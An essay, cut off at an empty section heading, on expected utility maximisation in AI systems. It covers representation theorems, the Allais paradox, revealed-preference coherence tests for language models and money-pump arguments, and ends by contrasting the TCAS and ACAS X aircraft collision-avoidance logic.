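# Expected utility maximisation as a practical decision procedure in AI systems

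## The rule, and four ways a system can be said to follow it

Expected utility maximisation is a rule for choosing between options whose outcomes are uncertain. To follow it, an agent lists the possible outcomes of each option and gives each outcome a probability and a utility, which is a number for how much the outcome is worth. The agent then chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. A utility function assigns a utility to every outcome, and a cost is a negative utility.

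The rule is much older than computers. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, traces its history in *If We Succeed* (2022). In the seventeenth century, the theologian Antoine Arnauld proposed that people should maximise expected value. Daniel Bernoulli later replaced money with utility, and in the twentieth century John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone with suitably consistent preferences can be viewed as following the rule. According to Russell, the founders of AI needed a notion of intelligence to build on, and they chose rational choice over the imitation of human thought.

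Using the rule is harder than stating it. In *How does real world expected utility maximization work?*, XiXiDu (2012) asked other members of LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI, how they did it, taking as an example a visit to New York by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder. To compute that the trip would maximise his expected utility, Yudkowsky would have needed to know what he wanted and express it in numbers precise enough to add up. He would then have needed to list every action open to him and every state of the world that each might lead to, and assign each state a probability. He would have had to consider the chance of a plane crash, the crime rate and, unless he had some cut-off for remote possibilities, the chance of abduction by aliens. Since calculating takes time and effort, he would also have had to calculate whether it was worth doing, and before that whether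 that calculation was worth doing, with no obvious place to stop.

Footnotes to the post raise harder questions: which preferences are stable enough to plan on, how to assign a utility without having to "pull a number out of thin air", and how the sum should allow for mistakes in the model behind it. The last footnote is a mathematical observation that any finite list of actions maximises infinitely many different quantities. A record of what somebody did therefore cannot, by itself, show what they were maximising.

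In reply to the post, one commenter described expected utility as a tool for thinking clearly about matters where instinct is poor, such as insurance and lotteries, but advised against trying to calculate it explicitly. Another pointed to choices where real numbers are available. When deciding whether to drop a class, this commenter used past grades to estimate the probability of getting the mark a scholarship required, assigned values to passing, sitting through the course and doing the paperwork to switch, and dropped the class if the calculation favoured dropping it. On the regress, a third conceded that a chooser has to start with something more basic than an expected utility calculation (game-playing programs start with a fixed allowance of computation). A commenter also noted that Yudkowsky had never mentioned expected utility in connection with the trip.

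XiXiDu was not satisfied. If intuition supplies both the probabilities and the utilities, he asked, why not assign whatever utility gives the desired result?

A longer reply, *Real-life expected utility maximization*, gives "don't" as its best one-sentence advice on using the rule. It argues that people choose by intuition, and that thinking harder mostly means applying more intuition to their first intuitions. The rule is still useful as a standard, because nobody can call a habit of thought a bias without some model of unbiased choice to compare it with. Someone who notices a particular departure from the model can correct it and leave the rest of their thinking alone. A commenter on this reply recalled a decision analysis course for engineers in which every decision had to have discrete options, so "Should I go to New York this week, or not?" qualified but "What should I do this week?"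 did not. XiXiDu objected that people who invoke expected utility for their largest goals and ignore it for plane tickets should explain where they draw the line. One answer was that nobody needs exact calculations to compare options that differ enormously.

These replies concede most of the challenge, since nobody in either discussion claimed that a person could carry out the full calculation over every action and every state of the world. The economist Herbert Simon had already raised this complaint in 1955, when he asked for a theory of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually possess, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. But a machine differs from a traveller because its designer can write down a short menu of actions, enter a table of costs and set a time limit. XiXiDu's questions then become items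 in a specification. How far the designers of actual AI systems have done this varies a good deal.

### The formula, with an umbrella

For an action A with possible outcomes o₁, o₂ and so on, the expected utility is

EU(A) = P(o₁ | A) × U(o₁) + P(o₂ | A) × U(o₂) + …

Here P(o | A) is the probability of outcome o if the agent chooses A, and U(o) is the utility of o. Philosophers disagree about how to read "if" when the choice is itself evidence about the state of the world. The readings agree in cases like the next example, where carrying an umbrella has no bearing on the weather.

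The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through the example with a 0.6 probability of rain. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry without an umbrella is worth 10. A second set of utilities ranks the three outcomes in the same order but reverses which option has the higher expected utility.

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
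|---|---|---|---|
| First utilities: take umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| First utilities: leave it | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Second utilities: take umbrella | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second utilities: leave it | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |

Let p be the probability of rain. With the first utilities, leaving the umbrella is worth 10(1 − p) and taking it is worth 5 whatever the weather, so the better choice changes at p = 0.5. With the second, leaving it is worth 8 − 6p and taking it is worth 4, so the better choice changes at p = 2/3. A switch point is the probability or utility value at which expected utility predicts that the choice will change. A forecast of 0.6 lies between these two switch points, so the two sets of utilities lead to different choices.

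So the rule needs more than a ranking of outcomes. Russell and Song make the same point with four numbers in *Rational Decisions*, a set of slides for Berkeley's introductory AI course. One option leads to 0 or 40, another to 20 or 30. A player who guards against the worst case prefers the second option, and still does if all the numbers are squared, because squaring keeps their order. A player who compares averages, with even chances, also prefers the second option at first, by 25 to 20, but switches to the first after squaring, by 800 to 650. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes the choice based on averages.

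### Four claims

One commenter in 2012 held that human brains already maximise expected utility, or something near it, without conscious effort. Another suggested instead that expected utility maximisation approximates what the brain does. They disagreed about whether the rule is the brain's actual mechanism or a description that happens to fit. People discussing AI systems mix up the same two senses of following the rule and add two more.

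Suppose a device by the front door has a light that means "take the umbrella", and its owner has the first set of utilities. The device reads the forecast, does the multiplication, and lights up when 5 is more than 10(1 − p). It computes expected utilities and picks the option with the highest. That is a claim about its decision procedure, the steps a system actually carries out to choose, so checking it requires examining the device's internal workings.

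A cheaper device has a single instruction, to light up if the forecast is above 50%. It holds no utilities and multiplies nothing, yet it gives the same signal as the calculating device except at exactly 50%, where the options tie. It is an as-if maximiser, meaning that its choices match those of some expected utility maximiser, whatever happens inside it. Russell and Song say explicitly that rationality in the textbook sense requires no more than this, and give a lookup table for perfect tic-tac-toe as an example. Still, people often confuse choosing like a maximiser with calculating like one. A comment under the reference entry *Expected utility agent* warns against sliding from "can be viewed as" to "is", and adds that most conclusions people draw from labelling something a maximiser rest on assumptions about its insides that the theorems do not supply.

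Suppose the maker of a third device writes no instruction. The device starts by lighting up at random, and the maker trains it on the records of a few thousand past days. Each signal scores 5, 0 or 10, and a learning algorithm adjusts the device to raise its average score. The quantity that a learning algorithm adjusts a model to raise is called the training objective. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action or to probabilities of actions. If no training day had a forecast between 40% and 70%, the learned cut-off could fall anywhere in that gap, and the light might stay off on a 60% day. Although the maker trained the device on an expected-value objective, the device's choices may depart from the arithmetic, and it may contain nothing that resembles a utility.

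The claim about training is the one people most often stretch. Russell describes a reinforcement learning system, one that learns from rewards, as learning "a policy that maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards" (discounted, because later rewards count for less). That correctly describes the algorithm's objective. But he also notes that such algorithms may store either estimates of each state's value or a direct representation of the policy. Only in the first case does the finished system have anything to compare. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, lists loss functions and reward functions among AI's equivalents of utility functions, and counts an image classifier as an example because its training minimises expected error. The learning algorithm does the maximising here, as Naudé's wording allows, and the finished classifier need not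 weigh the consequences of the labels it gives. Even the claim about training needs care for the most capable current systems. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the primary pre-training method for these systems is predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), with reinforcement learning playing an important further role.

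The last device is a light bulb that is always on. Its designer knew that it rains on 60% of days in that town and that the device would receive no forecast. The designer calculated the expected utilities once, before the device existed, compared 5 with 4, and wired the light to stay on. The designer used the rule as a standard for judging designs, and could judge a lookup table, a neural network or a thermostat by it just as easily.

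A system may satisfy several of these descriptions, but evidence that it satisfies one is poor evidence that it satisfies another. For example, the calculating device with a broken forecast feed still computes expected utilities correctly, but its owner gets wet. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article separates three uses of the theory for people: an account of how they ought to choose, an account of how they do choose, and a predictor of their choices that may be wrong about the psychology. These correspond fairly well to the designer's standard, the decision procedure and the as-if maximiser, but machines also require a description that covers training.

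### What the textbooks define

The AI field defines its subject in terms of the rule, so readers of its literature could easily conclude that the matter is settled. In the first edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) judge an agent's rationality by its expected success, given what it has perceived. Their example is a man who crosses a clear street and is hit by a door falling from an airliner. He acted rationally, because the crossing would usually have succeeded and he could not have foreseen the door. The designer chooses how to measure success. They warn that if a cleaning robot is rewarded for the amount of dirt it picks up, some clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning to clean up. Russell later gave the name "standard model" to this arrangement, in which people define the objective and build a machine whose actions can be expected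 to achieve it.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Marcus Hutter (2003) starts from the observation that every task requiring intelligence "can naturally be formulated as a maximization of some expected utility". He defines the most intelligent agent as the one whose policy collects the most total reward on average across the environments it might meet, with each environment weighted by its probability. Since nobody knows the true probabilities, Hutter replaces them with a universal mixture over computable environments. The result is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent.

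AIXI maximises expected utility by definition, but it is uncomputable, so nobody can build it. Hutter therefore proposed a restricted version that is measured only against programs up to a given length l and running time t. It needs computation of the order of t × 2^l, and for programs of 100 bits, 2^l is already about 10^30. He acknowledges that a direct implementation is possible, at best, in toy environments.

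Both definitions therefore support the claim about designers' standards and leave the others open. A task can be formulated as maximising expected utility even if the system performing it never calculates one. Tic-tac-toe can be formulated this way, yet a lookup table plays it perfectly without using any probabilities. Russell has moved away from the idea that the ideal agent performs the ideal calculation. In an interview, *Defining Intelligence*, he stresses that a machine can do only so much computation before the world changes, and he prefers to ask for the best program that a given machine can run. An essay on the website Edge explains that picking the action with the highest expected utility can quickly become intractable, and that a decision to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car is of little use if it takes more than a few seconds. The best program under Russell's standard,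 which its advocates call bounded optimality, might well calculate no expectations.

Naudé reads the textbook tradition more literally, as adopting a decision theory, and concludes that it restricts AI to "small worlds", narrow applications where the outcomes are simple enough to list. This conclusion follows only for systems that carry out the rule. Language models now work across a very wide range of tasks, so either Naudé's restriction is wrong or these models do not choose by the rule in his sense, and we cannot tell which from the definitions.

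### Five questions for any system

Deciding takes evidence about particular systems, and it helps to put the same questions to each.

XiXiDu's traveller had not written down any options, probabilities or utilities. If a program computes expected utilities, somebody should be able to point to its menu of actions, the variable that holds its forecast and its table of utilities. If nobody can, the claim that it computes expected utilities lacks support. The claim could still be true, because a large neural network might hold these quantities in a form that researchers have not yet decoded.

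It matters just as much whether the utilities were fixed before the choices they are used to explain. Suppose the umbrella's owner leaves it at home on a day with a 60% chance of rain. Under the second set of utilities, that is the maximising choice. If he had taken the umbrella, an observer could have used the first set instead. An observer who can pick the utilities afterwards can never be wrong, and so has explained nothing. XiXiDu's example was a man who plays the lottery all day and assigns enormous utility to money won in lotteries. To avoid this problem, the observer can write the utilities down first, or estimate them from some choices and test them on others.

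A system can also calculate expected utilities correctly from sensible numbers but not use them to choose its action. For example, a program might print a table of expected utilities after a cruder rule has already picked the action. People do something similar when they choose by habit and find the reasons later, as one commenter in 2012 suspected the forum's own members of doing. An engineer can test whether comparing expected utilities determines the choice by tracing the path from the calculation to the action, or by disabling the comparison and seeing whether the action changes.

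A sharper test is to change a probability or a utility and check whether the choice changes as the calculation predicts. If the owner comes to mind the umbrella less, so that being dry but burdened is worth 7 instead of 5, the switch point should fall from 50% to 30%, because 10(1 − p) equals 7 at p = 0.3. The calculating device switches at 30% as soon as someone enters the new utility, while the device with the 50% instruction still switches at 50%. Varying only the forecast would not have distinguished the two. Doubling all the utilities should leave the switch point unchanged. A choice that only moves in the right direction is much weaker evidence, since a rule like "be more careful when rain is more likely" would also produce it.

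The remaining question is whether the rule predicts the system's choices, or performs, better than a simpler rule. With the first utilities, a person who considers only the worst case also takes the umbrella on a 60% day, so seeing him take it doesn't show which rule he follows. With the second utilities, a person who considers only the worst case still takes it, while one who maximises expected utility leaves it. A comparison of performance should also count the computation each rule requires. In a town where the forecast is 60% every day, the bulb that is always lit does as well as the device that multiplies.

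## What the theorems prove, and how choices can be tested against them

The umbrella example began with utilities of 5, 0 and 10, which somebody had simply written down. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to get such numbers out of an agent's preferences, provided the preferences meet four conditions. The preferences are between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, the four conditions, or axioms, are:

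- Completeness. Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity. An agent who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity. If B lies between A and C in the agent's preferences, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence. If the agent likes A at least as much as B, then mixing each of them with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, leaves that preference as it was.

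If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. Conversely, any agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, the two things that differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Decision theorists call this kind of result a representation theorem.

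The umbrella example shows where utilities come from. If staying dry without an umbrella has utility 1 and getting wet has utility 0, then by continuity there is some probability p for which the owner finds carrying the umbrella exactly as good as a lottery with chance p of the first outcome and the second otherwise. The utility of carrying the umbrella is then p. Leaving the umbrella at home is such a lottery, in which the chance of staying dry is the chance that it doesn't rain. An owner who switches at a 50% chance of rain therefore has p = 1/2, and one who switches at 2/3 has p = 1/3. These are the two sets of utilities from the earlier table on a new scale. For longer lotteries, independence lets us replace each outcome with its equivalent mixture of the best and worst outcomes, which reduces the lottery to a single chance of the best outcome. That chance is the lottery's expected utility.

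Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but in 1954 Leonard Savage derived them from preferences. His agent chooses between acts, which assign a consequence to each state of the world. For example, cracking an extra egg into an omelette gives a large omelette if the egg is fresh and a ruined one if it is rotten. If preferences between acts satisfy Savage's axioms, they determine both a utility function and a single set of probabilities for the states. His counterpart to independence, the sure-thing principle, requires that if two acts have the same consequences whenever an event does not happen, the choice between them should depend only on their consequences if it does.

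Neither theorem describes anything inside the agent. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay by Yudkowsky, illustrates this with a hospital administrator, Robert, who has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If Robert succeeds, he will spend as if he had put a consistent price on a life (leaving aside options too large for what remains of his budget). Suppose he funds everything that costs less than $500,000 per life and nothing that costs more than $600,000, and no option falls in between. Then a price of $510,000 fits his spending as well as one of $590,000. He may have neither figure in mind, and may even think it taboo to price a life, but simply move money around until he can't see how to save anyone else. Some philosophers take utility to measure something real, such as strength of desire, but they need arguments beyond the theorems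 to support this.

### A pattern that no utility function fits

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published two choices that most people make in a way that is inconsistent with expected utility theory. The choices are easiest to understand as gambles on a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
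| C | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| D | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Asked to choose between A and B, most people take A, since a 10% chance of $5 million looks better than an 11% chance of $1 million. Asked to choose between C and D, most take D, the certain million. Write u for the utility of each prize. Preferring A to B means

0.10 u($5m) + 0.90 u($0) > 0.11 u($1m) + 0.89 u($0)

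and taking 0.89 u($0) from both sides leaves

0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0) > 0.11 u($1m).

Preferring D to C means

u($1m) > 0.89 u($1m) + 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0)

and taking 0.89 u($1m) from both sides leaves

0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0).

The two results contradict each other whatever the three utilities are. As the table shows, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so by the sure-thing principle they should not affect either choice. On the remaining eleven tickets, A is identical to C, and B is identical to D.

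A chooser can fail this test without being erratic. The philosopher Lara Buchak's rule starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the gain from each step up to a better one, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the function squares the probability and the three prizes are worth 0, 1 and 2, A scores 0.02 against 0.0121 for B, and D scores 1 against 0.9901 for C. The rule therefore favours A and D, which is the usual pattern, while expected utility with the same values favours A and C. Somebody following Buchak's rule would be entirely predictable, but no expected utility maximiser would make the same choices.

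The choices also do not show which axiom has failed. Helzner (2026) points out in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* that most readers see a violation of independence, but the philosopher Isaac Levi explained the same choices by giving up completeness and keeping independence.

### Any record fits some utility function

The Allais choices can be made consistent with expected utility maximisation by counting regret as part of the outcome. Somebody who takes C and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain million and will presumably regret it, so perhaps the outcome should be described as "$0 and regret", with its own utility. With the prizes again worth 0, 1 and 2, a utility below −9 for "$0 and regret" makes D better than C, and A is still better than B.

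People do feel regret, so this has some plausibility, but nothing limits the method. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, describes an agent who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. Although its preferences seem circular, the agent has maximised utility throughout if a banana at time 1 is worth more to it than an apple at time 1, a carrot at time 2 more than a banana at time 2, and an apple at time 3 more than a carrot at time 3. Bales also shows that any behaviour maximises utility if we assign positive utility to each thing the agent did and zero to everything else. By this method, an umbrella light that goes on and off at random is a perfect maximiser, and would still be one if every signal had been reversed. The claim that a system acts as if it maximised expected utility therefore rules nothing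 out until somebody restricts the utilities, as the 2012 footnote about finite lists of actions implied.

Testing choices against expected utility maximisation starts with fixing the list of outcomes in advance. Suppose an umbrella's owner cares only about being wet, being dry but burdened, and being dry and free, in ascending order of preference. Any single choice fits the theory, because some utility for the middle outcome will explain it. Two choices at different forecasts may rule out every such utility, because the same utilities must explain both choices and each probability constrains them differently. If he takes the umbrella at a 40% chance of rain but leaves it at 60%, no utilities in that order can explain both choices, because leaving it becomes less attractive as rain becomes likelier. As Bales notes, the probabilities must also be restricted. Otherwise, an observer could again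 explain any choices, for example by saying that the owner disbelieved the second forecast.

An observer who specifies the wrong outcomes can wrongly conclude that someone is not maximising expected utility. Perhaps the owner was carrying a heavy box on the 60% day, and the umbrella was more of a burden than usual. A failed test shows only that the behaviour, as the observer described it, does not maximise expected utility, so a critic can always dispute the description. The critic should then have to say what the better description predicts about the next choice.

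### Tests for finite records

Savage's axioms apply to preferences over every conceivable act, and nobody has a record of all those preferences. Some of the axioms, including continuity, impose no restriction when the set of options is finite. Economists in the revealed preference tradition have therefore worked out the conditions a finite set of choices must meet if some maximiser could have made it. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes turning three of these results into scores for language models and other AI systems. Each score is a penalty that equals zero when some set of probabilities, utilities, or both would account for the system's answers. The scoring requires no correct answers, because it compares the system's choices only with one another.

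The first result, by Bruno de Finetti, concerns only probabilities. Suppose a system gives a coin a 0.6 probability of heads and a 0.7 probability of tails, an example Arbital also uses. A bettor sells the system half a ticket on each side, where a whole ticket pays $1 if its side comes up. The bettor collects 30 cents and 35 cents, pays out 50 cents however the coin lands, and keeps 15 cents. Gamblers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that one exists exactly when no probability distribution matches the stated probabilities. Andrews's penalty is the largest guaranteed profit per dollar of total stake, which is 0.15 here and can be computed by linear programming.

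Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem gives a way to test whether spending choices fit a utility function. Suppose a shopper has $9 to spend on each of two days. On the first day, apples cost $2 and loaves $1, and the shopper buys four apples and one loaf. On the second, the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys one apple and four loaves. Each day, the shopper could have bought the other day's basket for only $6, but didn't. The choices form a cycle, with each basket preferred to the other, which is impossible for a shopper who has stable tastes and likes having more of things. Afriat's theorem extends this check to cycles of any length, and shows that choices fit some well-behaved utility function exactly when they contain no such cycle.

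The test gives only a pass or fail, so Afriat also proposed an index of how badly the data fail. To compute it, the tester shrinks the budgets used in the comparisons until the contradictions disappear, and the index is the fraction of the budget that remains. For the shopper, this is 6/9, or two thirds, so the penalty is one third. When another basket costs exactly as much as the budget, the index can give a perfect score to data that fail the test. Andrews proves that such ties have probability zero if the tester draws prices at random and the system always spends its whole budget.

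Passing Afriat's test is evidence of consistent tastes, but it doesn't show whether the shopper maximises expected utility, since the shopper faced no uncertainty. The third test, which Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published in 2015, does check for this. It applies to an agent who divides money between claims that each pay $1 in one state of the world. Here is a case with two states.

| | Price of a rain claim | Price of a dry claim | Rain claims bought | Dry claims bought |
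|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, $5 to spend | $2 | $1 | 2 | 1 |
| Second choice, $12 to spend | $1 | $1 | 4 | 8 |

These choices pass Afriat's test, because the agent could not have afforded the second portfolio on the first occasion. Still, no expected utility maximiser with diminishing returns to money would make both. In the first choice, the agent buys more rain claims than dry ones, although rain claims cost twice as much. Since extra money is worth less where the agent already has more of it, this makes sense only if rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather, which means a probability of 2/3 or more. In the second choice, the prices are equal and the agent buys more dry claims, so the probability of rain can be at most 1/2, which contradicts the first choice.

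Echenique and Saito's condition catches every contradiction of this sort. An agent who maximises expected utility, and buys some of every claim, will buy each up to the point where

probability of the state × value of one more dollar there = price of the claim × a constant for that occasion.

The tester pairs payoffs, with the larger on the left and the smaller on the right, so that each state and each occasion appears as often on the left as on the right. The tester then divides the left-hand price by the right-hand price in each pair and multiplies the results. The unknown probabilities cancel because the states balance, and the constants cancel because the occasions balance. This leaves a product of ratios, each of which divides the value of an extra dollar at a larger payoff by its value at a smaller one. With diminishing returns, the product cannot exceed 1. In the table, 2 rain claims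 are paired with 1 dry claim, and 8 dry claims with 4 rain claims. The price ratios are 2/1 and 1/1, so their product is 2 and the choices fail the test.

Andrews turns this into a graded score by multiplying the larger payoff in each pair by a number e below 1, and counting the pair only if that payoff is still the larger. Andrews then looks for the highest e at which the choices pass. In both pairs in the table, one payoff is double the other, so e is 1/2 and the penalty is also 1/2.

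Andrews's main argument for these tests is that each condition is necessary and sufficient. Most earlier work checked language models for particular lapses, but a model may avoid all of those and still be incoherent in some other way. A system that passes one of the full tests has met everything the standard implies for the recorded choices, so no other test of that standard could reject it on the same data. The result covers only those choices, however, and almost any system would pass with just three or four easy ones. Computers can easily generate thousands of varied problems, which makes the tests better suited to software than to human volunteers. Andrews found no published work that applies the Echenique–Saito test, or one like it, to language models.

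A perfect score also doesn't show how a system makes its choices. A program that always spends half its money on rain claims and half on dry-weather claims passes the Echenique–Saito test on any number of choices. Its spending matches that of a maximiser who thinks rain and dry weather equally likely and values each doubling of money equally, so it is an as-if maximiser even though it has no beliefs or utilities. If someone tells the program that the chance of rain is now 90%, it still spends half on each claim, whereas the same maximiser, if it believed the forecast, would spend 90% on rain claims. The basic test would miss this difference if nobody changed the forecast, because it lets the analyst pick whatever fixed probabilities fit best.

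Andrews says that coherence is not a sufficient standard for good behaviour, since the beliefs and values that fit a coherent system could both be terrible. It is also not obvious that every system should pass a coherence test. Many people prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds. They may fail the test, but some would call their preference sensible caution. Where such caution is welcome, Andrews suggests using weaker axioms, for which finite tests also exist.

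Real agents also sometimes make mistakes. Helzner allows for this with a model in which an agent is more likely, but not certain, to choose options with higher expected utility. A single parameter controls how much more likely. At zero, the agent picks at random, and at infinity, it always picks the option with the highest expected utility. In trials on simulated agents whose true settings he knew, Helzner could estimate this parameter well, but he could infer little about the agents' beliefs and utilities from their choices, because a change in beliefs could offset a change in utilities. An analyst may therefore have good evidence that an agent is close to maximising expected utility and still know little about its beliefs or utilities.

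### Must a capable AI pass?

Some writers think that sufficiently capable AI systems will pass such tests without being trained to. The argument goes back to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and to Yudkowsky, and rests on the idea that incoherent agents lose things they value and get nothing in return.

In Arbital's example, a diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner has a slice of mushroom and pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swaps for onion and then for mushroom, both for free. Each swap is for a slice the diner prefers, but the diner ends up with the original slice and one penny less, and a hundred rounds would cost a dollar. Philosophers call this a money pump, and it works only on a diner whose preferences are circular.

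Yudkowsky builds another money pump for a simplified version of the Allais choices. The player prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. A switch is initially set to the certain $1 million, and a coin toss will decide whether the player gets whatever the switch is set to or nothing. Before the toss, the player is choosing between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, and so pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the player wins the toss, the choice is now between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, and the player pays another penny to move the switch back. Whichever way the coin lands, the player would have done better to leave the switch alone.

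A player who sees the second offer coming can escape by declining the first, or by sticking to the original plan, so this pump works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. Yudkowsky admits that his examples are not proofs. For a proof he cites Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he reads as showing that any rule for acting on observations either amounts to Bayesian updating or does worse than some Bayesian rule. He also concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but argues that a powerful machine will still look coherent to people if its circular choices are too subtle for them to notice.

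Bales, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, breaks the argument into three claims: that money pumps support every axiom, that advanced AI will avoid money pumps, and that knowing such an AI acts as if it maximised expected utility would help predict its behaviour. He rejects all three, the last because of the triviality problem.

He answers the first claim by observing that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might refuse to run even the smallest risk of some disaster. It would pay a penny to remove the risk whether it was 10%, 1% or 0.01%. That may be odd, but the agent gets a lower risk for its penny each time, so this is not a money pump.

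Completeness is more contentious. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who prefers neither a military career nor the priesthood to the other, yet isn't indifferent, because a slightly higher military salary would not settle the choice. Suppose this person gives up the better-paid military post for the priesthood, then gives up the priesthood for the military post at the lower salary. Neither swap goes against a preference, but the person ends up with something worse than they started with. This works as a money pump only on people who ignore their past choices. Others can keep their incomplete preferences by refusing any option worse than one they have already given up. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has argued that no money pump argument for completeness succeeds for advanced AI. Bales suspects that one does succeed if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves, but he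 does not pursue the question.

Part of the dispute is over what a preference is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, completeness holds automatically if preferences are just dispositions to choose, since the agent has to pick something, but is doubtful if they are judgements about which option is better. An observer who only watches choices can therefore insist on completeness. But the careful careerist takes the lower-paid post if it comes first and refuses it after holding the better one. To fit both choices with one utility function, the observer has to count "the lower-paid post, having given up a better one" as a separate outcome. This repeats the regret manoeuvre and removes some of the content that made completeness worth having.

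The second claim is that advanced AI will avoid exploitation. Bales grants that developers and markets will select for competence, but doubts that competence requires full immunity to money pumps. An agent loses money to a pump only if somebody knows about its flawed preference and can exploit it. Company boards face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce the same circular preferences as the pizza diner's: two of three directors prefer X to Y, a different two prefer Y to Z, and another two prefer Z to X. An agent with perfectly coherent preferences can still lose everything to a fraudster, or to an investor who understands the market better, so effort spent on coherence might do more good elsewhere. An AI with circular preferences would also have a reason not to build a coherent successor, because the successor would sometimes pay for things that its maker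 considers worse.

Computational limits also apply to agents that merely act as if they maximised expected utility. If the full calculation is intractable, an agent whose choices always match its results must have solved an intractable problem. The agent can avoid this by describing the world coarsely or by approximating, but then the prediction is only that AI will come close to maximising expected utility, and nobody has specified how close.

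The board is perhaps a weaker example than it looks, because an outsider can't usually make it a long series of carefully chosen offers, whereas anyone can make thousands to a public AI system and keep the ones that work. Andrews cites researchers who have already constructed Dutch books and money pumps against language models. Bales acknowledges that an adversary with access to an AI's code might find some kinds of exploitation easier, but doesn't pursue the point.

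He thinks weaker versions of the argument may survive. Theorists could drop continuity, or keep it as a simplifying assumption without claiming to have proved it. They could claim only that pressure to be competent pushes AI towards coherence, most strongly in situations that it meets often and where someone can profit from its mistakes. And they could restrict the utilities in advance, for instance by arguing that AI systems will tend to have simple goals, although this requires knowledge of the systems that the original argument was supposed to make unnecessary. On this weaker view, an AI that trades electricity all day against professional dealers should have fairly consistent preferences about electricity, but its preferences about pizza might still be circular.

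## ACAS X: an aircraft collision-avoidance system that minimises expected cost

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is software that tells pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed its logic for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which began formal research on the system in 2009. The engineers gave each unwelcome event a cost, so the system's utilities are explicit and don't have to be inferred from its choices. In flight, the software picks the advisory with the lowest expected cost, which is the same as maximising expected utility if each cost is treated as a negative utility.

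### The hand-written rules of TCAS

Large airliners already carry an older system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Its logic is a set of rules that people wrote and adjusted over several decades. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) describes how the rules work.

TCAS first divides the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder, by the closing speed. An intruder 6 nautical miles off and closing at 720 knots is 30 seconds away. The intruder meets the first condition for being a threat if this time, after an allowance for possible acceleration, is below a threshold. Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* gives a threshold that rises from 15 seconds at low altitudes to 35 at high ones, so the same intruder could count as a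 threat at cruising altitude but not near the ground. TCAS also checks the vertical separation.

If the intruder passes both, TCAS projects its path as a straight line. It calculates how far apart the aircraft would pass if its own pilot waited five seconds and then climbed at 1,500 feet a minute, and does the same for a descent. With a few exceptions, it chooses the direction that avoids crossing the intruder's altitude, provided this gives a required minimum separation. Otherwise it chooses the direction that gives more separation, or the descent if they tie. Last, it picks the mildest instruction in that direction, such as "do not climb faster than 500 feet a minute", that still gives the required separation.

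TCAS works from a single estimate of where the aircraft are and never multiplies a probability by a cost. It uses wide margins to allow for the chance that one of the aircraft will manoeuvre, but these margins also produce alerts when nothing is wrong. More than 80% of recorded TCAS alerts in the United States occur during normal operations, according to *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013).

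Like the umbrella light that comes on above 50%, the rules contain some trade-off between safety and nuisance, but nobody can see what it is or change it in one place. Kochenderfer and colleagues say that the justification for some of the rules "has been lost". The latest version, 7.1, has only a few changes to the logic, but they took nearly six years to develop and validate.

### States, advisories and costs

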